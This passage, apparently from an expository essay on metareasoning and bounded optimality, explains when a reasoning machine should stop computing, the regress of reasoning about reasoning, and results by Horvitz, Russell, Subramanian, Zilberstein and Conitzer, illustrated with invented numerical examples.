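$$\mathrm{EVC}^M(S,I,r)=\int u_o(\pi)\,p(\pi\mid S,I,r-r^M)\,d\pi-u_o(\pi^0)-u_i(r),$$

where S is the method, I is the problem and π⁰ is the result the machine starts with. The patient waits for all r seconds, but the machine works on the diagnosis for only r − r^M of them.

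Go back to the method with k = 0.5, and suppose the machine doesn't know whether it faces a calm case, where delay costs 0.05 a second, or an urgent one, where it costs 0.2. One second of metareasoning would tell it. These are the net values, again for invented numbers:

| Policy | Calm case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Know the cost for free and stop at the best time | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Always stop at 4.6 seconds | 0.67 | −0.02 |
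| Spend a second finding the cost, then stop at the best time | 0.62 | 0.03 |

Compared with always stopping at 4.6 seconds, spending a second on metareasoning loses 0.05 in the calm case and gains slightly more than that in the urgent one. It is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of the urgent case is above about 0.48. The machine would have to estimate that probability, which is a task one level further up.

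Comparing metareasoning with always stopping at 4.6 seconds makes metareasoning look too good, because 4.6 seconds is a poor fixed stopping time on a ward with many urgent cases. If 30 per cent of cases are urgent, a designer who knows this can set the machine to stop every time at 3.3 seconds, for an average value of 0.49. Taking a second to find the cost averages only 0.44. With these numbers, a full second of metareasoning never beats the best fixed stopping time, whatever the share of urgent cases. But if metareasoning took a tenth of a second, it would average 0.53 at the same 30 per cent, which is better than the best fixed time.

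Comparing every possible sequence of computations would usually take far too long, so in Horvitz's greedy version the machine considers one small, preset amount of computing time per cycle, as Protos does. It spends time on metareasoning in every cycle, including the last, when it only decides to stop. If a tenth of every second went on metareasoning in the calm case, the best net value would drop from 0.67 to about 0.64.

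### One step at a time

Russell and Wefald arrived at a similar scheme, which they set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book of the same year. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the book's central chapter. The machine always has a default action α, the one that currently looks best. A computation S may change its mind, so that a different action α_S looks best afterwards. If only the length of the computation matters to its cost, its value is

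$$V(S)=U(\alpha_S)-U(\alpha)-TC(|S|),$$

where TC is the cost of the time taken. The ideal procedure is to keep running whichever computation has the highest value until every value is negative, and then to take the default action.

U(α_S) isn't available in advance, so the machine has to estimate it. The estimate is manageable for what Russell and Wefald call a complete computation, after which the machine acts. A partial computation may lead to more computing, so its value depends on what the machine would compute next, what it would do after that, and how likely each course is.

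They made two simplifying assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the machine compares single computations rather than whole sequences of them. Under the single-step assumption, which one-step estimates rely on, it treats each computation as if it were the last before acting. The meta-greedy assumption is harmless if the computations are valued correctly. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) defines the full value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus its cost. A machine that always picks the computation with the highest full value follows the best plan, even though it picks only one computation at a time. But the full value is generally intractable to calculate, so the single-step assumption replaces it with a tractable estimate that is wrong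 in some cases.

In a game, the calculation then becomes quite simple. Suppose the best move so far has estimated value α and the machine is considering a computation about a rival move. If p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimate, the expected benefit is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx.$$

Only new estimates above α count, because otherwise the machine plays the same move as before. If the computation concerns the move that already looks best, the benefit comes from the chance of finding that move worse than the runner-up.

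The program can therefore ignore much of the game tree, because a position is irrelevant if no change in its value could change the preferred move. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013, first presented in 1990), Russell applied this test to single positions. Russell and Wefald's earlier Othello program, MGSS*, generated all the replies to a move at once. The new version generated them one at a time and could stop as soon as the rest were not worth examining.

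Russell played the new program against alpha-beta search, with both sides evaluating positions the same way. Against a search two moves deep, each program won 8 games, and the new program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, it won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, or about one for every sixty. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, but the difference in positions is too large to be luck. These counts don't include the time the new program spent calculating which positions to examine. Russell says that the exact formula for this is not easy to evaluate during play, and his program used an approximation and tables prepared in advance.

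### Where the one-step estimate fails

Suppose a machine can take a sure option worth 0.5 or a rival that it currently values at 0.3. One computation will move its estimate of the rival to 0.45 or 0.15, with equal chances. If the estimate rises to 0.45, a further computation will move it to 0.9 or 0, again with equal chances. Each computation costs 0.02. (The numbers are invented.)

Write V(b) for the expected value of acting at once on beliefs b. With the notation slightly changed, the one-step estimate for a computation c in *Learning to select computations* (2017) is

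$$VOC_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}[V(b')]-V(b)-\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where b′ stands for the machine's beliefs after the computation. After the first computation the rival is worth at most 0.45, so the machine would still take the sure option. The expected benefit is zero, the estimate comes to −0.02, and the machine stops.

The full value of a computation uses V*(b′), the value of continuing optimally from b′, in place of V(b′). If the estimate rises to 0.45, one more computation followed by the better choice is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.68. If it falls to 0.15, the machine takes the sure 0.5. The average is 0.59, so the first computation is worth 0.59 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.07. A machine that relies on the one-step estimate loses this 0.07 because it never runs the first computation, and so never reaches the point where the second has a one-step value of 0.18 and it would continue.

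*Learning to select computations* states that stopping by the one-step estimate is optimal if returns diminish, so that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise the machine deliberates too little. The paper gives the example of deciding whether to evacuate before a tornado. Staying put when the tornado does come is so dangerous that one reassuring simulation can't justify staying, but two or more might. Horvitz's exponential curve has diminishing returns throughout, which is why a machine that checks a little at a time does well on it. With the sure option and the rival, the decision doesn't improve after the first computation alone but improves a good deal after the second.

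When the one-step policy stops computing at the wrong time, it stops too early. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that wherever the one-step policy computes, the optimal policy computes too. If taking one more step and then acting beats acting now, the best plan that starts by computing must also beat acting now. The runs in which Protos kept computing while expected utility fell don't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact one-step values. Protos had only estimates of those values, so it could err in either direction.

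The same paper shows that the optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the rival's final values in the example are 0.9, 0 and 0.15, perfect information is worth 0.1, so the limit is five computations. The optimal policy uses one and a half on average.

One remedy is to treat several computations as a block. If the machine had to choose between stopping and running both computations regardless of the first result, it would value the block at 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06 and run it. In Horvitz's greedy version, this means choosing a larger preset amount of computing time. But the machine does useless work if the amount is too large and stops early if it is too small, so choosing the amount is another decision about how to reason. Examining longer plans one by one also takes a lot of computation, because with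 ten possible computations at each point there are already a thousand sequences of three.

In practice the shortcut often works anyway. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), which Horvitz co-wrote, assumes that the machine will never stop to think again after the current step. The paper acknowledges that this ignores later chances to improve the plan, but its algorithms performed well in tests. The single-step assumption can also undervalue computation for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) points out that the agent carries the beliefs a computation produces into later steps, where they affect which situations it gets into. A computation that can't change the present action may still be worth running because it could improve a later one.

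### Dividing time between planning and solving

Metareasoning can do more than decide when to stop. A program may also plan how to solve a problem before it starts, for example by rearranging a network of probabilities so that the calculation runs faster. Horvitz and Breese called the question of how much time to give to each activity the metareasoning-partition problem. They wrote the total time as

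$$t=t_e+t_m+t_{mm},$$

where t_e is the time spent on solving the problem, t_m the time spent on planning and t_mm the time the machine needs to work out the division between them. They treated t_mm as a small constant, because the machine only has to put numbers into a formula that somebody has already derived.

In their main model, planning raises the speed of the solving. After t_m seconds of planning the speed is K = k₀ + l·t_m, where l measures how effective the planning is. The result is worth 1 − 1/(K^b t_e^a), with a and b as constants that describe the method, and each second of delay costs c. The best division is then

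$$t_m^*=\frac{1}{l}\left[\left(\frac{(bl)^{a+1}}{c\,a^{a}}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b+1}}-k_0\right],\qquad t_e^*=\frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{k_0}{l}+t_m^*\right).$$

Horvitz and Breese leave the constants as symbols. For example, if a, b, l and k₀ are all 1 and each second of delay lowers the result's value by 0.01, the machine should plan for 3.6 seconds and solve for 4.6. This gives a net value of 0.87 before accounting for t_mm. Without planning, it should solve for 10 seconds, which gives a net value of 0.80. In this case the machine should spend almost half its time on metareasoning, and it still finishes sooner than it would without planning.

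If the machine starts out three times as fast, with k₀ at 3, it should plan for only 1.6 seconds, and planning gains just 0.006. Working out how to divide the time would cancel that gain if it took more than about 0.6 seconds. If delay is also penalized ten times as heavily, the formula gives a negative planning time, so the machine should start solving at once. Even within this simple model, the right share of time for metareasoning depends on the machine's starting speed and the penalty for delay.

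They also considered a machine that has to reach a fixed standard as soon as possible. It should go on planning as long as another second of planning saves more than a second of solving. If the result improves as 1 − e^(−K·t_e) and has to reach a fraction f of its full value, this rule gives

$$t_m^*=\frac{\sqrt{-l\ln(1-f)}-k_0}{l}.$$

(Horvitz and Breese's printed solution has an extra term that follows from their own condition only if l is 1.) With k₀ at 0.5, a machine that doesn't plan needs 4.6 seconds to reach 90 per cent. If each second of planning adds 1 to the speed, the machine should plan for 1 second and then spend 1.5 seconds solving the problem. If each second adds only 0.1, it shouldn't plan at all to reach 90 per cent. It should plan to reach 99 per cent, but this reduces the total time only from 9.2 seconds to 8.6.

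Horvitz and Breese value planning ability over an agent's working life by averaging the gain over the problems the agent is likely to meet and multiplying by the number of problems. This assumes that the solution to one problem doesn't affect the next. Horvitz considered that assumption often invalid when he listed the lack of a preference model for whole histories as an open problem.

The constant t_mm stops the regress at the third level, but only because the machine is given k₀, l, a, b and c. Horvitz and Breese said they were still gathering the measurements for one application. If the machine had to estimate the constants for each new problem, the top level would no longer take little computation, and the machine would have to decide how carefully to estimate them. Horvitz and Breese allow for uncertainty about how well planning works by averaging over a probability distribution, which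 somebody also has to supply.

### Horvitz's replies to the regress

Horvitz's 1987 paper, which raised the problem of "infinite analytical regress" in a footnote, also defines bounded optimality, which requires a system to choose the strategy with the highest comprehensive value, given a problem, the available resources and an allocation of resources to the metalevel. The allocation limits metalevel effort, but it is an input to the definition, which does not cover how to choose it.

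By 1990 Horvitz had come to think that the worry about regress rested largely on two mistaken assumptions. One is that a metareasoner has to represent most of the problem it controls, which would make it as complex as the object-level reasoner and just as much in need of control. Horvitz replied that a designer can often build a much simpler one that uses only a few features of the object-level work. For example, the stopping rule for the exponential curve needs two numbers, k and C, while the object-level task is to calculate probabilities in a large network, which is NP-hard in general.

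This is a good answer to the claim that metareasoning is never worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the simple metareasoner reaches the right decisions. Its one-step estimate leaves out later computations, and the case of the sure option and the rival shows that this can lead to a poor decision. In 2015 Horvitz and three co-authors proved that optimal metareasoning for planning under uncertainty is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. They considered even this too slow to be practical, and they noted that deciding how long to spend on it starts the regress again. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that the numbers of possible states and actions grow from one level to the next. It agrees with Horvitz that some metareasoning can be better than either none or an attempt at the optimum.

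The other assumption is that control decisions are sensitive to small errors in the metareasoning. If they were, each level would have to check the one below it carefully. Horvitz reported that in his models the decisions appeared insensitive to small changes in accuracy, and he believed that sensitivity was the exception. Insensitivity is to be expected where value changes smoothly with time, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its highest point. In the calm case above, stopping a full second too early or too late lowers the net value from 0.67 only to about 0.65 or 0.66. Small errors also matter little when the machine decides whether to spend a second finding out how much delay reduces the value. If urgent cases make up 45 per cent of the total but the machine estimates 50 per cent, it metareasons when it shouldn't and loses about 0.003.

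With a hard deadline, however, a small error can make the answer worthless. A machine that plans to stop at 4.9 seconds may miss a 5-second deadline if it misjudges its own speed by a few per cent. Horvitz accepted that some control decisions would be sensitive, and suggested that designers work out the implications of higher-level control in advance for those cases. His evidence that control decisions are generally insensitive came only from the models he had built.

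He also suggested that the series of levels might converge. Even if the ideal agent relied on an endless hierarchy of analyses, the value of its reasoning might come close to its limit after a few levels, as the sum of an infinite series can after a few terms. The stopping example shows how this could happen. In the urgent case, a machine that otherwise always stops at 4.6 seconds would gain about 0.25 from knowing how harmful delay is, if learning this took no time. Deciding correctly whether to spend a second learning it can improve the result by at most 0.055. So a further analysis to get that decision right could not be worthwhile in the urgent case if it took longer than about a quarter of a second.

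The stakes shrink from one level to the next here because of the chosen numbers, and Horvitz gave no proof that they shrink in general. Mongin's firm, whose recommended rule changes at every level, is a reason not to assume that they do. Convergence also helps an agent only if it has some idea of how fast the gains are shrinking, because otherwise it can't tell whether the next level is worth the computation.

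Horvitz conceded that the regress matters more to anyone who wants to verify that a decision procedure is absolutely optimal, especially if the higher levels can be arbitrarily complex. He wrote that the best design for some agents in some environments could include a very large, or in theory infinite, tower of analyses. He mentioned Lipman's theorem and the philosopher Saul Kripke's use of a transfinite hierarchy to deal with a similar regress in the definition of truth. He hoped that analysis would lead to finite designs even for such agents, but he did not derive one.

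Horvitz himself wanted only to make object-level reasoning more valuable by adding one or a few levels that took little computation, and he thought that a single level probably offered the greatest gains. But he pointed out that a system with a metareasoner and nothing above it still follows a policy that metareasoning is worth the computation it takes. The designer has made that decision for the system, whether or not he has analyzed it. Horvitz suggested that designers could do more of this analysis in advance and give the machine simple rules based on a few observable features of each problem. Such rules don't give the best response to every problem, but they give good responses on average.

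## Optimising the program instead of each thought, 1991 to 2003

In 1991 Russell and Wefald judged rationality by the designer's choice of program, and Russell and Subramanian turned this idea into a formal theory in 1995.

In their view, the flaw in metalevel rationality is that it evaluates one decision at a time. By that standard, an agent can never justify a series of computations that is second-best for the current decision, but a designer can, because a quick rule may do best over all the decisions the agent will face. The two standards coincide only for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation.

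Russell and Subramanian found a precedent in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Abraham Neyman proved that if each player is instead a program whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The programs are limited in memory rather than speed, but the result, like bounded optimality, depends on choosing programs instead of actions.

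### What a machine can do in time

The theory represents an agent's behaviour as an agent function f from everything the agent has perceived so far to its action at that instant. One possible action is to do nothing, as the agent does while it is still thinking. An environment consists of a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. Together, f and the environment determine a history, which the utility function U scores.

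Computing comes in with the machine. At each time step, machine M takes the program l, the program's internal state i and the latest percept o, and produces a new internal state and an action a:

$$M:(l,\,i_t,\,o_t)\mapsto(i_{t+1},\,a_t).$$

M can execute only a limited number of instructions per step, so the action is often "nothing yet". Running l on M for every possible series of percepts gives an agent function, Agent(l, M). The functions that M can produce in this way are its feasible ones:

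$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M)=\{f : f=\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)\ \text{for some}\ l\in\mathcal{L}_M\}.$$

A function is computable if some program eventually gives its outputs, and feasible only if some program gives them at the right time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but its clock would run out first. Bounded optimality requires only the best feasible agent function, whereas perfect rationality requires the best of all agent functions, which isn't feasible in chess.

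### Sorting mail against the clock

To show that one can find such a program, Russell and Subramanian chose a simple machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Its decision rules, here neural networks, each have a fixed running time and a quality, which is the probability of choosing the right bin. A program is a fixed sequence of these rules. When the machine learns that the next letter is about to arrive, it acts on the highest-quality rule it has completed.

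If the next letter will come at a known time, the best program is the single most accurate rule that finishes before then. If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time. With a random deadline, a sequence of rules may be better, because a quick rule run first provides an answer if the deadline interrupts a slower one.

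In one of their examples, three rules have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the first rule and then the second, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7, and one of quality 0.5 from then on. This sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the second rule alone is worth the same, and no program does better. If the first rule had quality 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30, while the best single rule would still be worth 0.25.

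Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter with 40 networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of postcodes correctly. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute for both the best sequence and the best single network, where the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

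The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so the gain in a real sorting office could be quite different. The proof of optimality covers only fixed sequences of the given rules. A machine that could inspect each letter and pick a network to suit the handwriting might do better, but this machine can't run such a program. The example does show that an agent can be bounded-optimal without any metareasoning. The sorter runs its list of rules until the next letter arrives and never estimates the value of another second's computing, so the regress doesn't arise.

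### The best program up to a constant factor

Exact optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

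$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n),$$

where kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times the memory). A second version of the definition uses average results instead of the worst ones.

The constant speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control when they stop. A program given extra time may not use it, and the world changes in the meantime. For ordinary problems, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, the definition picks out exactly the algorithms that computer scientists already call optimal up to a constant factor.

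This standard makes general theorems possible, but some poor agents meet it. Suppose a program always needs 6 seconds to find the best answer and every deadline falls at 5 seconds. On its own machine it never answers in time, so it achieves nothing. It is still asymptotically bounded-optimal, because it would meet every deadline on a machine 1.2 times as fast. Meeting the definition shows little more than that a program is, in Russell and Subramanian's words, "basically along the right lines".

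### When nobody knows the deadline

In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a way to turn programs designed for known deadlines into one that works when the deadline is unknown. Russell and Subramanian later used this method to build a program they call universal, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal no matter how the value of an answer depends on time.

Let ε be a time too short for any program to produce an answer. For each j, let l_j be the best program for a known deadline of 2^j ε. The universal program runs l₀, l₁, l₂, … in turn, with time limits of ε, 2ε, 4ε, …, and keeps the best answer so far.

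To see how much speed this costs, suppose that a rival program is interrupted at time t, between 2^j ε and 2^(j+1) ε. Its answer can't be better than that of l_(j+1), which is the best program for a deadline at least as late as t. On the same machine, the universal program completes l_(j+1) by

$$\varepsilon(1+2+4+\dots+2^{j+1})=\varepsilon(2^{j+2}-1)<4\cdot 2^{j}\varepsilon<4t.$$

On a machine four times as fast, it therefore finishes before t. The universal program needs almost the full factor of 4 in the worst case, when the interruption comes just after 2^j ε. If the interruption comes exactly at 2^(j+1) ε, a factor of 2 is enough. If each l_j is only asymptotically optimal, with its own constant k_j, the universal program needs a machine 4 × max k_j times as fast.

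Doubling is also the best fixed rate of increase. If each time limit is r times the one before, the same argument gives a factor of r²/(r − 1), which has its minimum of 4 when r is 2 and is 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3.

With the three rules from the mail example and ε at 1 second, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The best programs for these deadlines are, in order, to do nothing, run the 2-second rule, run it again, and run the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. It is never behind the best sequence on the original machine, and it is ahead at every moment from 2.75 seconds on. Its expected value is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for that sequence.

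That comparison gives the universal program better hardware. On the original machine, it finishes the 7-second rule at second 11, after the deadline, and its expected value is 0.16. A designer who knew the distribution of deadlines could therefore get over 50% more value from the same machine. Part of this gap comes from needlessly running the quick rule twice, and removing the repetition raises the program's value to 0.21. The rest comes from not knowing the deadline.

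The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until the signal comes. If each second has a fixed cost instead, there is no signal, so Russell and Subramanian supply an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that cost reaches before it acts. The universal program stops once one of its answers is that good. But the level changes with the cost of time, so someone has to work it out for each cost, much as Simon's seller would have to work out the lowest offer to accept. Russell and Subramanian don't cover deadlines that arrive without warning.

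In 1993 Zilberstein and Russell extended the method to systems of several components, such as one that interprets an image and passes the result to a planner. If the total running time is known and the components form a tree with limited branching, their algorithm can work out how much time to give each component in a number of steps proportional to the size of the system. If the deadline is unknown, the system can be run repeatedly, doubling the total time with each run, as before.

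### The designer's own limits

In all of these constructions, somebody had to find the programs before the agent could run them. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, writes that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer, "but the burden still exists". He argues that designers will usually be unable to find a provably best program, because designing one is itself an intractable problem.

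The mail sorter already shows the beginnings of this, even though it can only run through a list of rules. With 40 rules there are about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality, and the best sequence must be one of them. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by building long sequences from the best shorter ones, which takes a number of steps proportional to n²L for n rules with a total running time of L. That is manageable for 40 rules. But John Binder showed in 1994 that if a method can learn about the distribution of deadlines only by looking up its value at one time after another, the number of lookups it needs can grow exponentially.

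Russell answers that the search takes place outside the agent. The designer can use a bigger computer and take months without holding up the patient or the letter. Das agrees that it makes more sense to demand a great deal from a designer once than from the agent at every decision. Suppose a search for a better sorting program costs 50,000 dollars and the result saves a tenth of a cent per letter. The search pays for itself after 50 million letters. At six letters a minute, one machine would take about 16 years to sort that many, and a hundred machines would take about two months.

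This is a good reason to think hard about a program that many machines will run for a long time, but it doesn't settle when the designer should stop looking. He has to decide whether to spend the 50,000 dollars before he knows what the search will find, which is the same kind of decision the agent faced about its next computation. The stakes per decision are much smaller once the cost is spread over millions of letters, so a rough guess may do little harm, and the designer's regress is less serious in practice. But a designer who claims to have spent the right amount on the search would still need an argument for it.

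Learning can take over part of the search. Russell and Subramanian consider a method that observes training episodes and learns the best rule it can for each possible running time, along with an estimate of that rule's quality. Suppose that each learned rule is within e of the best possible rule for its running time, and each estimate is within d of the truth. The sequence that looks best on these estimates then has an expected value within

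$$e+2d$$

of the bounded-optimal program's. The rules themselves can lose at most e. The estimates can lose d by making the chosen sequence look too good, and another d by making a better one look too bad. With e at 0.02 and d at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds only with high probability, since the training episodes might be unrepresentative.

Estimating one rule's quality to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 letters under the standard statistical bound. At six letters a minute this takes three days, and the machine can test several rules on the same letters. Learning is therefore practical here if later letters resemble those from the training period. The theorem also assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known.

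In this result, the learning method is outside the agent and doesn't use the agent's time. Russell and Subramanian left open what happens when the agent learns for itself. Such an agent may change its environment by learning, so that its past experience becomes a poor guide. If its memory is too small, there may be no stable best configuration, and it would have to adapt to its near future and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. When an agent learns for itself, the learning method is part of its program, so somebody also has to choose how much time to give it.

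Russell has since recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which one can find the best program, and working up from there. The mail sorter is one such starting point. How far this approach can go is an open question, and Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

### Which problems should a designer expect?

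Das's second objection would remain even if the designer had unlimited computing power. The best program is best only for an expected set of problems, and there is no agreed way to specify that set. The formula represents it as the probability distribution p(E), which the theory takes as given.

A designer who is wrong about the distribution of deadlines can choose the wrong program. Suppose, with the same three sorting rules, that each deadline falls at either 5 or 7 seconds. The 5-second rule always finishes in time and is worth 0.5. The 7-second rule is worth 0.7 if the deadline is late and nothing if it is early, so it is better only if more than 71 per cent of deadlines are late. A designer who expects 80 per cent to be late installs the 7-second rule and expects a value of 0.56. If only 40 per cent are late, he gets 0.28, which is less than the 5-second rule would have given him.

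He could correct that mistake by counting deadlines for a day, but Das is mainly concerned with agents that must learn how to act in unfamiliar surroundings. Das considers a player who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. An optimal strategy exists if the payouts come from fixed distributions and the player discounts future winnings by a constant factor. If the distributions change, or if an adversary sets the payouts, it is hard even to say what "optimal" means. Das also imagines someone who makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and earns a point for each correct one. Many learning algorithms would suit the task, and none is clearly best across all the subjects she might have to predict.

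The range of problems matters too. A program that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets may have to do each of these worse than a specialist program would on the same computer, so a weakness at one task doesn't show that the program is badly designed. Das suggests that some of the shortcuts in human reasoning may be justified as parts of a brain that is near-optimal for all its tasks taken together.

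He still calls bounded optimality the right goal, but he proposes judging agents on the problems they would meet if someone deployed them in the real world, and settling for the best known program instead of a provably best one. For an agent that manages a person's money, his test is whether we would be happy to let it manage ours.

This is sensible engineering advice, but it does not settle which distribution is correct. "The problems it would meet" are in the future, and for a trading program they depend partly on what the program does, since its trades move prices. Past data can narrow the range of reasonable distributions, but two designers with the same data can still disagree about how likely a crash is, and so about which program is bounded-optimal.

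### How hard it is to choose computations

Moving the problem to the designer matters partly because an agent has trouble choosing its computations well on its own. Conitzer and Sandholm examined three versions of that choice in 2003 and found all of them computationally hard.

The first problem was how the newspaper should divide its computing time between cities. This is hard even though the newspaper knows its savings in advance. It would be easy if each extra unit of computing time always saved less than the one before, but Conitzer and Sandholm think that this pattern usually fails at some point. Many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces nothing, and others get stuck, then improve again after switching to a different kind of search.

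In the second, an agent with limited time must decide which possible actions to evaluate. Their example is a robot that can dig at one of three sites. One site has a 1 in 8 chance of holding gold, worth 5. Another has an even chance of holding silver, worth 3, and the third has an even chance of holding copper, worth 2. Not digging is worth 1. With 5 units of time, the robot can run two tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver or for copper if it doesn't.

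That plan has an expected value of 2.28. A robot that tests for silver and then for copper, whatever the first result, gets 2.25, and one that runs no tests gets 1.5. The hardness result applies to finding the best first test, and here a fixed plan that took no thought gets nearly all of the benefit of testing. This is only one small case, but it shows why useful metareasoning needn't be hard even if optimal metareasoning provably is.

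The third version is harder still. A robot stands at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it acts only if it is certain. It has three tests:

| Test | States that allow "yes" | States that allow "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | Staircase | Any |
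| Do I hear a dropped object land? | Staircase, hole | Hole, canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | Staircase, hole | Any |

Where a state allows both answers, each is equally likely. If the robot has time for one test, it should ask whether it is inside a building, since no other single test can make it certain. This is worth 1/3. If it has time for two, it should begin by dropping an object. If it hears the object land, it should then ask whether it is inside. If it hears nothing, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while any plan that begins with a different test is worth at most 1/3. A robot that relied on one-step estimates would begin with the wrong test when it has time for two.

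Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning such tests is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that this class contains problems much harder than the NP-complete ones. The planning is hard roughly because a plan needs a next test for every series of answers, and the number of such series grows exponentially. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no quick way is known to check that a plan of tests is the best one, so a designer given the right plan might be unable to confirm it. The problem is still NP-hard if each state allows only one answer to each test.

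A designer can do the work beforehand and has to do well only on the cases the agent is likely to meet, not on the worst ones. Conitzer and Sandholm, who say they are not arguing against metareasoning, suggest looking for fast approximate methods and for special cases with fast exact ones. They also suggest algorithms for meta-metareasoning to control the metareasoning, which would add another level to the regress.

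### Exact control of inexact algorithms

Zilberstein proposed a more modest standard, in which optimal metareasoning controls approximate object-level algorithms. He placed such systems between those that merely approximate the right answer and those that are bounded-optimal. The designer starts with an algorithm that improves its answer over time, without claiming that it is the best one, and then looks for the best possible rule for when to stop it.

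With Eric Hansen, Zilberstein published a method for this in 2001. The designer runs the algorithm on many sample problems and records how often an answer of quality q improves to quality q′ in the next time step. If U(q, t) is the value of acting at time t with an answer of quality q, the value of being in that position is

$$V(q,t)=\max\Big\{U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'}p(q'\mid q)\,V(q',t+1)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing and then stopping at the best time. Working backwards from the latest possible time produces a table of whether to stop at each quality level and time step. With 100 levels of quality and 1,000 time steps, this takes about 10 million simple operations, which a computer can do quickly in advance. The agent then only has to check the quality of its answer and look up the entry.

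In an invented example, an algorithm with a set-up phase starts with an answer worth 0.4. After one more step it is certain to have an answer worth 0.45, and each step after that has an even chance of finding one worth 0.9. Each step lowers the net value by 0.06. A one-step estimate puts the gain from the first step at 0.45 − 0.4 − 0.06 = −0.01, so a machine using that estimate would stop with 0.4. The table takes the later steps into account. If there is no deadline, the machine needs two more steps on average after the second answer, so that position is worth 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78. The first position is therefore worth 0.78 − 0.06 = 0.72, and the machine should continue.

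Optimal control of this kind is possible because the metareasoner only decides whether to stop a single algorithm or let it run. If it also had to divide time between several problems, or choose which test to run next, it would have to solve the problems that Conitzer and Sandholm proved hard. The algorithm also limits the quality of the result, since even the best stopping rule controls only how long the algorithm runs.

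The difference from bounded optimality is smaller than it first appears. If a machine can run only this algorithm, with one stopping rule or another, and looking up the table takes no time, then the program with the best stopping rule is bounded-optimal for that machine. The mail sorter is similar, because Russell and Subramanian took its networks as given and optimised only their order. Both proofs of optimality start from components that someone has already chosen, and neither theory shows that the choice was good.

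## Preferences over an agent's whole life, 1955 to 2026

The designers of the mail sorter and the stopping table had a score for every result before they looked for the best program. In 1990 Horvitz, who had tested Protos on single decisions, wanted to compare reasoning systems over a long run of cases. To score them, he needed a function that combines the outcomes of all an agent's responses into one measure of preference, but he pointed out that decision analysts had few tools for building one.

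As an approximation, Horvitz had proposed an independent-challenge model, which treats each challenge and the agent's response to it as separate from all the others. If challenge i comes up with probability p_i, and program l's response to it has utility u_i(l), the program's value over N challenges is simply

$$V(l)=N\sum_i p_i\,u_i(l).$$

A shared ventilator shows how the independence assumption, which Horvitz himself doubted, can fail.

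### One ventilator for the whole ward

Suppose a ward has one ventilator. Half the patients are severe cases and gain 0.6 from it, and the rest are mild cases and gain 0.1. Anyone put on the ventilator is still using it when the next patient arrives, so the next patient goes without it. Program X ventilates everybody it can, and program Y ventilates only severe cases.

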